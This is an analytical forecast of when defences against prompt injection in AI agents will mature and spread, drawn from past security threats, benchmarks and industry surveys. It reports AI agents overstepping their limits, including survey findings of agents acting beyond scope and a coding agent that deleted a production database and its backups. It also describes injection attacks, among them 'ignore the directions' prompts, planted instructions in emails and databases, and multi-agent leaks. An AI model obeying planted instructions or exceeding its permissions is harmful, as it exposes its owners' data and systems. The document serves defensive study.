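Selection bias is most severe for the time between recognising a threat and having a workable defence, because a list of defences leaves out threats that nobody has learned to stop. This wait was one year for HTTPS, six for firewalls, about six for MFA and 16 for zero trust, with a median of six.

*Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (Elovici and Rokach, 2014) starts from threats instead. For five threats, it compares the year of the first report with the year of the first patent application for a countermeasure.

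| Threat | First report | First patent application | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced persistent threats (long, well-funded intrusions) | 2006 | 2008 | 2 years |
| Distributed denial of service (flooding a site from many machines) | 1999 | 2001 | 2 years |
| Botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | 1999 | 2004 | 5 years |
| SQL injection | 1998 | 2004 | 6 years |
| Phishing | 1987 | 2004 | 17 years |

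Elovici and Rokach conclude that users should expect two to three years without an effective product, but their own dates suggest at least six. The median gap is five years, and they allow at least another year for a patent to become a product. The phishing figure is uncertain because they date the first incident to 1996 elsewhere in the paper, but using that date leaves the median unchanged.

The match with the six-year median for the four defences is encouraging, but patents are a crude measure. Programmers could already prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries in 1997, seven years before the first patent application. A patent application also doesn't show that the product worked, and phishing and denial-of-service attacks still occur.

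### The base rate

| Wait | Fastest case | Median | Slowest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition to workable defence | 1 year | 6 years | 16 years |
| Recognition to 50% adoption | 8 years or less | 23 years | 41 years or more |
| Recognition to 90% adoption | 12 years | 26 years | more than 47 years |
| Workable defence to 50% adoption | 2 years or less | 22 years | 35 years or more |
| Workable defence to 90% adoption | 6 years | 25 years | more than 41 years |

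The base rate is about 25 years from recognition to 90% adoption, with a range from 12 to more than 47 years. It is also about 25 years from a workable defence to 90% adoption, with a range from six to more than 41 years. By the rank argument, a fifth exchangeable case would have a 60% chance of falling inside each range and a 20% chance of falling below it. The 60% figure is probably too high, given the doubts about exchangeability.

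The 25-year figures are not very reliable, because changing the HTTPS date alone would cut them by more than half. The lower ends of the ranges are more reliable. On the main dates, none of the four defences reached 90% of its population within ten years of recognition, and the one that came closest did so only among large organisations with keen security staff.

The median wait is about 25 years whether it is counted from the threat or from the defence, because both medians come from HTTPS, whose defence arrived only a year after the threat. For zero trust, the defence came 16 years after the threat. A forecaster should therefore choose the row that matches the new case, and should start counting adoption time only once a workable defence exists.

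## Judging whether agents have a workable defence yet

The base rate measures adoption from the year a workable defence appears, so a forecaster has to decide whether AI agents have one. A defence is workable if an ordinary organisation can obtain it and it stops most planted instructions, even when the attacker rewrites them after each failure.

### Dating the threat

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence told the model to ignore the directions above it and write "Haha pwned!!" instead, and the model did. Willison, a software developer, named the attack prompt injection the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks but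 had no idea how to beat this one reliably.

In Goodside's example, the person typing the request also supplied the hostile text. Agents fetch text themselves, so an attacker can leave instructions for them on a web page or in an email. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described this indirect form in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, which *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) traces to February 2023. Real products had this weakness. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a crafted email extract confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything.

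September 2022 is the better date for when the problem was recognised, because Willison was already describing it as a general problem for software built on language models. Using February 2023 instead would shorten each lag by only five months. Either way, about four years had passed by December 2026.

### How long earlier threats waited

The five threats that Elovici and Rokach studied give a rough idea of how long a defence takes to appear. But their table shows gaps of two to 17 years, while their text says that industry took one to six years to react. The text dates both phishing and SQL injection from 1996, but that still leaves a gap of eight years for each. For SQL injection, that date is two years earlier than the one in the table. No threat in the table has a gap of one year, which was the usual delay before the first scientific paper. The two measures may have been mixed up, though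 this is a guess.

Elovici and Rokach probably overestimate some gaps. They searched for patents that used a threat's name, so they would have missed a patent on a defence invented before the name caught on.

If each patent took a year to become a product, the five waits were 3, 3, 6, 7 and 18 years. The waits for HTTPS, firewalls, multi-factor authentication and zero trust were about 1, 6, 6 and 16 years. Of these nine threats, three had a defence within four years and seven within seven years. On that record, agents had about a one in three chance of a workable defence by now, and an almost four in five chance by late 2029. Both figures are too high if the lists leave out threats nobody ever learned to stop.

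### An argument that no full remedy will come

In December 2025 David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a reason to think prompt injection might be one of those threats. SQL injection and buffer overflows belong to a family of attacks in which a computer treats data as instructions. In a buffer overflow, overlong input spills into memory that the computer may then execute. The remedies work because databases and processors handle data and instructions differently. Some processors, for example, tag each area of memory with its purpose and enforce the distinction.

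A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Detecting injections, training models to ignore them and marking outside text as data are all attempts to add one. Parameterised queries removed the problem for SQL injection, but David C expects these measures only to make attacks harder. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool.

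OpenAI admitted in the same month that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

The usual reply is that nobody needs to remove prompt injection if a fooled agent can do no harm. Suppose an assistant can read CVs and write summaries but can't invite anyone to an interview. A candidate who hides instructions in a CV may get a flattering summary, but nothing more. David C largely agrees, provided that ordinary software enforces the limits, because hidden instructions can't override its rules.

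The disagreement is mainly over jobs that need the dangerous access. An assistant that answers email has to read strangers' messages and send replies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can still leak sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. Limits on access, which are enough for the CV assistant, are therefore not enough for the email assistant.

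David C argues convincingly that the model itself can't guarantee protection. But a workable defence only has to stop most attacks, and the argument doesn't show how rare successful attacks can become, which has to be measured.

### What each defence guarantees

| Defence | How it works | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model practises on injections and learns to ignore them | Nothing, though fewer attacks succeed |
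| Filters | Separate software checks incoming text or outgoing actions | Nothing, though fewer attacks succeed |
| Human approval | The agent has to ask before certain actions | A person can stop the action, if software enforces the rule |
| Least privilege and isolation | The agent gets only the access its task needs, apart from other systems | A hijacked agent can't use access it doesn't have |
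| Separating the plan from the data | The agent fixes its possible steps before it reads outside text | Outside text can't add a step |

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for working prompt injections. Training on more attacks doesn't always help, and Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which it left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times. Attackers who adapt have defeated many published defences that rely on training or filters.

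Companies combine filters with the model's own resistance to attacks. Anthropic runs filters that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a second filter that blocks dangerous actions before they are carried out. An attack then has to get past both kinds of filter as well as the model.

Human approval is harder to evaluate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes workplace tasks with confusing instructions and complicated permissions, where a careless agent might leak data or buy something without permission. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol caused such unintended outcomes in 18.8% of cases, and a written policy on when to ask the user reduced this to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, the policy reduced the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

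These tasks tested carelessness, so they provide little evidence about attackers. The policy was also just text in the model's instructions, so nothing forced the model to ask for approval, and an injection might stop it from asking. Software that blocks a payment until someone clicks a button doesn't have that weakness, but it depends on the person reading the request. That can fail, as it did when the Uber contractor accepted a login after repeated prompts. *Trident* (2026), which presents a recent defence, tested it with every approval request granted, which is probably a fair model of a busy user.

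### CaMeL on one task

CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, is the best-known design for separating the plan from the data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3pm.

1. A "privileged" language model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message to that address.
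2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the channel's messages and labels them as untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" language model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address. The interpreter stores the address with its untrusted label, and the privileged model never sees it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a security policy, which takes into account where the address came from and who may read the message. It then allows the action or refuses it.

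Suppose an attacker posts a message telling the agent to forward the company's client list. The message may mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tools and the program has no step that forwards a client list, so the attack fails however persuasive the wording. This is a much stronger assurance than training or filters can give.

An attacker could instead post a false address for Bob. The program would then run as planned and send the message to the wrong person, unless the policy in the last step prevents it. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample policies forbids direct messages to any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. It would stop the attack but also block messages to Bob's real address, which came from the same channel, so the user would have to supply or approve the address.

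Outside text can also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue, a forged invoice could trigger the payment. The plan must therefore be safe along every path, including the ones the user doesn't expect.

### What CaMeL costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, which a team of agents carried out with five language models. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests used no security policies, so refusals like the one over Bob's address would lower the share further.

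Most of the failures happened because CaMeL has to plan before it sees any data. In several cases, an agent could not find records for the exact machine or dates in the request and returned nearby ones instead. An ordinary agent might have noticed the mismatch and tried something else, but CaMeL's program carried on.

Most other defences share this difficulty. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 of them and found that 34 judge an agent's behaviour against the user's original request. It also found that most can't support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads, such as "Read my landlord's email and do what it asks". People want agents largely for jobs like that.

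CaMeL also needs more computing. In tests on small models, *CapLite* (2026) found that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per task, compared with 28,000 for an agent with no defence.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in CaMeL's protection when agents work in teams. A user asked a team of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent queried the database, a coordinating agent summarised the results, and another agent sent the message. CaMeL protected each agent. But the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address, and the coordinator included it in the summary. The sending agent treated everything from the coordinator as its user's request, so it added the email to its plan.

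The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark with 949 attacks per model, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The separate channels lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two models.

The average obscures a difference between models that matters for adoption. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, an old model, but never against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the GPT-5.5 result may only reflect which attacks the benchmark contains. Still, a company considering CaMeL for GPT-5.5 would see a clear loss of usefulness and no measured gain in security, so many companies will probably rely on the model's training instead.

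### Later designs

Researchers have since tried to reduce these drawbacks. CapLite, from November 2026, used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the undefended agent, and let no attacks through. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks in the same tests. But with CapLite, agents completed only about 29% of their tasks while under attack. With three less strict designs, agents completed 35% to 41%, but the designs let through between 214 and 676 attacks.

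CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT detects the gap in advance and prompts the model to repair the plan. To do this, it simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

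*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, the models wrote about 35 times as much text, but the bill was only $5.40, compared with $76.07 for FIDES, a rival design that tracks where information came from.

All these guarantees depend on the software that enforces them. CaMeL's interpreter can leave a "trusted" label on a value that an untrusted condition has influenced, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw. But programmers know how to fix that kind of flaw, whereas David C's objection concerns language models themselves.

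### How often attacks still succeed

The most detailed robustness figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card, the safety report for its Claude Opus 5 model. In the tests behind those figures, attackers could refine their attempts, and the model could reason at length before acting.

| Setting | Test | Attempts that succeeded, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Scenarios broken, with extra safeguards |
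|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% | 13 | 4 |
| Operating a computer | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% | 1 | 1 |
| Browsing | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 11 | 0 |

In coding, only about one attempt in 180 succeeded, but the attacker eventually broke a third of the scenarios. If all the scenarios had been equally weak, 200 attempts at each would be expected to break about 67% of them (1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200), so the weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios. An attacker who can send 200 emails cares more about the share of scenarios broken than the share of attempts that succeed, although repeated failures also make detection more likely.

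The coding result may make Opus 5 look more secure than it is, because the automated attacker had learned on earlier models. Much of the impressive browsing result is due to the filters. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in 71 of the 129 browsing scenarios when it ran on its own and in none with auto mode. Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in as many as 2.3% of real situations, if the scenarios were a random sample of them.

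The results for any model also depend heavily on the test:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacker, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | no figure |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, one attempt | 3.1% | no figure | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | no figure | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | no figure |
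| Message board with planted instructions | 52% | 0% | no figure |

The security company Gray Swan collected its attacks through public competitions. Anthropic used the smaller set of attacks and OpenAI used the larger one, so the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra aren't comparable. OpenAI designed the message-board test to provoke bad behaviour, which helps explain why Sol did so badly on it.

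Even the ranking of models can reverse between tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures for three versions of GPT-5.6. Luna was the most robust against OpenAI's own attacker, at 2.94%, but the least robust in Anthropic's results on the smaller Gray Swan set, at 43.9% within 15 attempts. A buyer who saw only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong model.

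Robustness is clearly improving. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an older Gray Swan benchmark, a single attack against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and ten attempts raised that to 33.6%. Those results aren't comparable with newer benchmarks, but two later comparisons each tested both models on the same attacks. In each, the success rate within 15 attempts fell by about two thirds, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

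Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on the Gray Swan benchmark. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. The supplier's email relied on such a claim, that company rules allowed an automatic reply. A model can therefore improve on the benchmark while becoming easier to fool in a related way.

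These results also call for caution because the companies ran or commissioned most of the tests on their own models. Trident avoided the newest models because their makers train them to resist the kinds of injection that common benchmarks use. Google DeepMind's automated attacker succeeded against models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and so benefits from such findings, but one working attack is enough to show that a model isn't immune.

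### A verdict on each safeguard

| Safeguard | Workable by December 2026? | Date | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Yes | before 2022 | Some jobs need the risky access |
| Isolation | Yes | before 2022 | Permitted channels can still carry data out |
| A separate identity for each agent | Yes | before 2022 | A hijacked agent keeps its identity |
| Logging | Yes | before 2022 | It detects attacks and doesn't prevent them |
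| Approval enforced by software | Yes, for rare actions | before 2022 | People approve out of habit |
| Training and filters together | Provisionally, in the best products | mid-2026 | Mostly companies' own tests |
| Plan separated from data | Not for ordinary organisations | none yet | Lost usefulness and specialist work |

For the safeguards dated before 2022, "workable" means that they do their own limited job. Access controls, certificates and logs are older than agents, and an organisation could apply them to its first agent. None of them stops a prompt injection, but together they limit what it can do and help the owner notice it. As with SQL injection, the defences did not have to be invented first, so any delay in using them is a delay in adoption.

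The verdict on training and filters is the most debatable. With extra safeguards, Opus 5 resisted attacks in 36 of 40 coding scenarios, 13 of 14 computer-use scenarios and all 129 browsing scenarios. That meets the standard of stopping most attacks, and companies can buy the product. If this counts as a workable defence, the wait was just under four years, from September 2022 to July 2026, compared with a median of six years for past defences. However, the July 2026 date applies to only a few products, and it should move later if independent attackers who target those products directly can succeed in most scenarios.

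Designs such as CaMeL give better guarantees but are about as mature as firewalls were in 1993, when a skilled team could assemble one from a free toolkit. Developers have to write security policies and specify the exact form of every tool's output in advance. FIDES already runs on Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, so a packaged version may come soon. Agents also complete fewer tasks under these designs, which is a bigger obstacle, though the loss is smaller for stronger models.

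Agents that must read strangers' text and also act widely without supervision have the weakest protection. Tech Times describes a review that scored 100 agents on how exposed they were, how much damage they could do and what defences they had. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer scored worst on all three. Many of them would not be worth having with narrow permissions, so their owners depend on the one safeguard whose date is still provisional.

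## Measuring how many deployed agents are protected

Most of the safeguards already exist and only have to be adopted, but nobody publishes a count of protected agents. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which organisations describe their own practices, and companies that sell security products paid for many of these surveys.

### Five surveys

The most detailed survey on safeguards is by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, for Cequence Security. *New Cequence & EMA Research* (Cequence Security) describes the sample, and *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) gives most of the results. *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (Salt Security, 2026) covers how well organisations can trace and stop their agents. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey on how much freedom agents have.

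*AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a much larger survey by Postman, which makes software for building APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu, another security specialist.

| Survey | Run by or for | Respondents | Published | Subject and main answer |
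|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA (Mascellino) | Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more staff that use or are evaluating agents | August 2026 | Whether an agent had acted beyond its intended scope: 65% yes |
| Salt Security | Salt Security | more than 380 technology and security professionals | October 2026 | Whether they can automatically stop a misbehaving agent: 17.5% yes |
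| Zorz | probably Illumio, whose vice-president comments on the results | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | October 2026 | Whether AI now takes actions that needed human approval a year ago: 70% yes |
| Postman (Pogorelec) | Postman | nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives | November 2026 | Whether each agent has its own identity: about a third yes |
| Zeltser and Yu | the two specialists | over 300 security professionals | September 2026 | How they secure AI: most often with general tools they already had |

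Cequence and Salt sell products that control agents, so alarming figures help their sales. EMA's 65% is less alarming than it looks because, according to TechInformed, it combines 29% who reported a measurable impact with 36% who reported a near miss. In a near miss, somebody caught the agent before it did material harm, so these reports, which make up over half of the 65%, are partly evidence that some controls work.

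Survey respondents probably overstate how well their agents are protected, because people tend to describe their own organisations generously. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% set agents up with the least access necessary. At least 61% were therefore confident without taking that step. In Zorz's survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. A forecaster should prefer answers to narrow questions, like the second one cited from each survey.

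The samples also differ too much to average their safeguard figures or to treat a difference between two surveys as a trend. In Salt's survey, 86.4% of organisations had agents, but in a Ponemon Institute survey published in March and reported by ASIS International, only 38% had fully or partly adopted them. Agents are spreading quickly, but not quickly enough to explain that gap. As with the old CSI/FBI surveys, the people who reply may also care more about security than those who don't.

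### The figures for each safeguard

Other surveys can fill some of the gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked about human review and about what happens when agents exceed their scope. The *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), by Cybersecurity Insiders with the security company Netskope, covers how organisations enforce their AI rules. Mills (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks*, cites a survey on identity by the software company Gravitee.

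| Safeguard | Share of organisations | Enforcement or claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | 54.5% (EMA) | Respondents say they enforce it for all agents |
| | about a third (Postman), 21.9% (Gravitee) | Claim to have it |
| Limited permissions | 32.7% (EMA) | Claim to have it |
| Permission checked when the agent acts | 34.2% (EMA) | Respondents say they enforce it |
| Isolation | no usable figure | |
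| Logging | 49% can audit every action (Zorz), 12.5% can trace every agent's full path (Salt Security) | Claimed ability |
| Human approval | 77% for at least the riskier tasks (Cloud Security Alliance) | Stated policy |
| Automatic stop | 32.2% (EMA), 17.5% (Salt Security) | Claimed ability |

Even the enforcement figures are self-reported, and no outsider checked them. For AI security in general, only 23% of respondents told Cybersecurity Insiders that they enforce their rules at the point of action. Another 31% relied mainly on written policies and staff compliance, and 11% had nothing.

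The figure for separate identities depends heavily on whether it counts every organisation that requires them or only those that enforce the requirement. In EMA's survey, 54.5% of respondents enforced a unique identity for every agent, and another 32.2% required one but did not enforce this consistently. Counting both groups would give 87%. Even the 54.5% is doubtful, because 47% of respondents had no reliable list of their agents, and an organisation that doesn't know how many agents it runs can't be sure they all have identities. If the two answers were unrelated, only about 29% would have both enforced identities and a reliable list.

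In Postman's much broader survey, about four in ten respondents had not worked out how agents should log in, and three in ten let agents use the same credentials as other programs. A company that does this can't cut off one agent without disrupting everything else that uses those credentials.

Permissions seem to be an unpopular control. When respondents in Zorz's survey named their two main controls for AI, a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the smallest share for any control. More than a quarter must use one, since some will have it as a third or fourth control. Instructions built into the AI itself ranked near the top, although an attacker who fools the model may get past them. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a study by Amazon's cloud business, based on interviews with 154 executives, recommended setting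 limits outside the agent for a similar reason.

Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that organisations don't want to disrupt a useful workflow, so they plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do. The same worry about disruption slowed earlier defences. As a result, agents have a lot of access. Cybersecurity Insiders reports that they could write to email at 40% of organisations, and to the systems that manage logins at 8%.

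Figures for logging fall as the questions become more exact. Salt's 12.5% is much lower than Zorz's 49% partly because it covers logging of the whole path from instruction to outcome, consistently and for all agents. Loose words such as "visibility" are nearly useless. In Zorz's survey, 84% claimed it. *Rubrik survey warns of AI agents outpacing security* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only 23% of more than 1,600 leaders claimed full visibility of their agents. Speed also matters, and only 15.7% of Salt's respondents could reconstruct an agent's actions from the previous day within minutes.

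The 70% figure for human approval counts organisations that dropped the requirement for some agent actions in the past year. They may still require approval for others. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 53% let agents work alone on low-risk tasks but reviewed riskier ones, 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% had fully autonomous agents. A company that reviews only riskier tasks could easily be among the 70%.

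Human approval is also the one safeguard that organisations are deliberately relaxing. Sites that adopted HTTPS almost never dropped it, but a company may drop approvals as its agents become more reliable, or because staff are tired of approving requests. A logistic curve only rises, so it would be the wrong tool for forecasting the use of human approval.

EMA's and Salt's figures for stopping an agent automatically differ by more than chance would explain. EMA sampled larger organisations and asked whether they could automatically contain an agent within minutes, which may be an easier test than Salt's. Only 11% of respondents told the Cloud Security Alliance that they automatically block an action outside an agent's scope. Most organisations can stop an agent by hand, but this may be too slow. Mills reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all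 its backups in nine seconds.

The data on isolation is the weakest. Zorz's respondents often named containment outside the AI as a main control, but their answers don't show how many agents run in properly separated compartments.

Zeltser and Yu's results help explain why the figures are generally low. Organisations relied most often on existing security tools and least often on products made specifically for AI. Relying on existing tools is sensible for permissions and logs, which are old techniques. But the credentials that agents use were among the assets least likely to have a dedicated control, and among those that respondents worried about most.

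### Counting agents instead of organisations

The surveys count organisations, but the forecast is about agents. Suppose five companies run ten agents each and give every agent its own identity, while five others run 100 agents each and let them all share credentials. Half of the companies are protected, but only 50 of the 550 agents (9%) are.

In Postman's survey, companies that design their APIs before the software around them were more likely to list their agents and give each one an identity. Yet they were also more likely to let agents share ordinary credentials (43.2%, compared with 23.0% of other companies), which Pogorelec attributes to the larger number of agents they run.

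Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, examined visits by AI agents to websites. In the sessions it judged legitimate, 97.7% of agents gave no verified information about what they were or whom they represented (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). The agents' owners may still have given them identities for internal use, so the figure measures what other companies can check.

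The other source is the review of 100 deployed agents that Tech Times covered in June 2026. Only 11% of the agents withstood a single hostile document. This comes closest to measuring protection from prompt injection, but the review counted each product once, however many people used it. It also came out before the July results, which we use to provisionally date when training and filters became workable.

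No survey shows what share of agents has every safeguard, but EMA's survey puts an upper limit on how many respondents had four of them. Only 32% had automatic containment, so at most 32% could have combined it with enforced identities, minimal permissions and checks at the moment of action. With 202 respondents, that limit could be about six points too high or too low, and the share with all four is probably well below it.

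### Guidance without much force

The joint guidance from May 2026 is the main official advice to organisations on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* notes that they also want people to approve high-impact actions. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that monitoring may include ways to interrupt or halt an agent.

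None of this guidance is binding. CISA (2026), one of the agencies behind it, calls its contents recommendations, although Mills writes that it "mandates" human approval for some actions. The agencies also concede that security tools for agents have gaps and that the relevant standards are immature.

The US standards agency NIST is still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Comments were open until April. NIST's wider AI Agent Standards Initiative promotes industry-led standards, according to ExecutiveGov. The web security nonprofit OWASP has a top ten list for agents, which is also voluntary. AI Cyber's *Winter 2026 Issue* (2026) introduces the list to security managers.

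Rules in widely used software could matter more than any of these documents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Salt found MCP components in 21.6% of its customers' systems in August 2026, up from 16.7% in January. Yet MCP's *Authorization* (2025) made authorisation optional, so software can follow the standard without checking whether an agent may use a tool. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, confirms that the July 2026 revision keeps it optional.

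Developers who do add authorisation must follow certain rules to comply with the standard. For example, the Model Context Protocol (2026) now forbids an agent's software from using credentials with any login server other than the one that issued them. But developers can avoid all these rules by leaving authorisation out, and WorkOS says that many developers still omit two of the older requirements.

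Binding rules are coming for at least some systems. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) points to US government purchasing requirements and the European Union's AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, after a postponement described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties will cover only agents that count as high-risk.

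In October 2026, according to Mills, JP Morgan Chase and Charles Schwab began blocking unauthorised outside agents from reaching customer accounts and moving money. The history of MFA suggests that automatic blocks like these change behaviour faster than guidance does. But a poorly protected agent can still get through if it is authorised.

### The Binance theft as a possible trigger

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record, 2026). Binance's investigation, covered by Futurism, described months of preparation that included holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

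The tool's importance is open to dispute. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If so, better staff checks might have prevented the theft as well as better agent security. But Segal also stressed that the tool belonged to Binance, not the attackers, which makes the case more relevant to companies that deploy agents.

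It is too early to see whether the theft has affected adoption. Three of the five main surveys came out before it and a fourth at about the same time, and none has a later wave for comparison. If a government or a large supplier responds within five to twelve months, as happened after SolarWinds and Blaster, it will act between March and October 2027.

### Where each safeguard stands

The recognition date for every safeguard is September 2022. The table places each one on the other four milestones, using organisations as the population.

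| Safeguard | Workable defence | 50% adoption | 90% adoption | On by default or required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | before 2022 | perhaps, at large organisations | no | not generally |
| Limited permissions | before 2022 | no | no | not generally |
| Isolation | before 2022 | unknown | unknown | not generally |
| Logging | before 2022 | about half for auditing, no for full tracing | no | not generally |
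| Human approval | before 2022, for rare actions | yes, for riskier tasks | no | not generally |
| Ability to stop an agent | before 2022, by hand | no, for automatic stopping | no | not generally |
| Training and filters | mid-2026, provisionally | unknown | unknown | in some products |

The entry for separate identity is uncertain because EMA's 54.5% has a margin of error of about seven points and covers only organisations with 1,000 or more staff. Human approval has passed 50% only as a stated policy, and nobody has measured how often software enforces it.

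The most useful starting points for a forecast are that about a third of organisations give agents separate identities, according to Postman's broad sample, and about a third of large organisations limit agents' permissions. For automatic stopping, Salt's 17.5% is the more cautious choice. Each share was measured only once, so the figures show the level of adoption in 2026 but not how fast it is changing.

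## Calculating dates for agent safeguards

The simplest forecast takes the recognition date for prompt injection, September 2022, and adds the lags of earlier defences.

### The unadjusted sums

Firewalls reached half of large organisations within eight years of the Morris worm, and nine in ten after about 12 years. At that speed, half of agents will have a given safeguard in 2030 and nine in ten will have it in 2034. Encrypted web connections (HTTPS) took 23 and 26 years to reach the same levels after the problem was recognised, which gives 2045 and 2048 for agents.

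Counting from a workable defence means giving each kind of safeguard its own starting date:

| Counting from | Half / nine in ten, at the speed of firewalls | Half / nine in ten, at the speed of HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the threat, September 2022 | 2030 / 2034 | 2045 / 2048 |
| Existing tools (identity, permissions, logging, isolation), available when the threat appeared in 2022 | 2024 / 2028 | 2044 / 2047 |
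| Models and filters that resist injection, provisionally workable in mid-2026 | 2028 / 2032 | 2048 / 2051 |
| Designs that limit what injected text can do, perhaps workable in 2029 | 2031 / 2035 | 2051 / 2054 |

The 2029 date is based on the nine past threats for which the wait for a defence is known. For agents, four years have already passed without a design like CaMeL that an ordinary organisation could use, so only the six threats with longer waits are relevant. Those waits were 6, 6, 6, 7, 16 and 18 years. The median is 6.5 years, which gives a date of March 2029.

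The two methods' dates differ most for safeguards that use existing tools, such as access controls and logs. If these safeguards spread as fast as firewalls did, the dates differ by six years, because a usable firewall took six years to develop and nobody had to develop access controls or logs for agents. If they spread as fast as HTTPS did, the dates differ by only one year.

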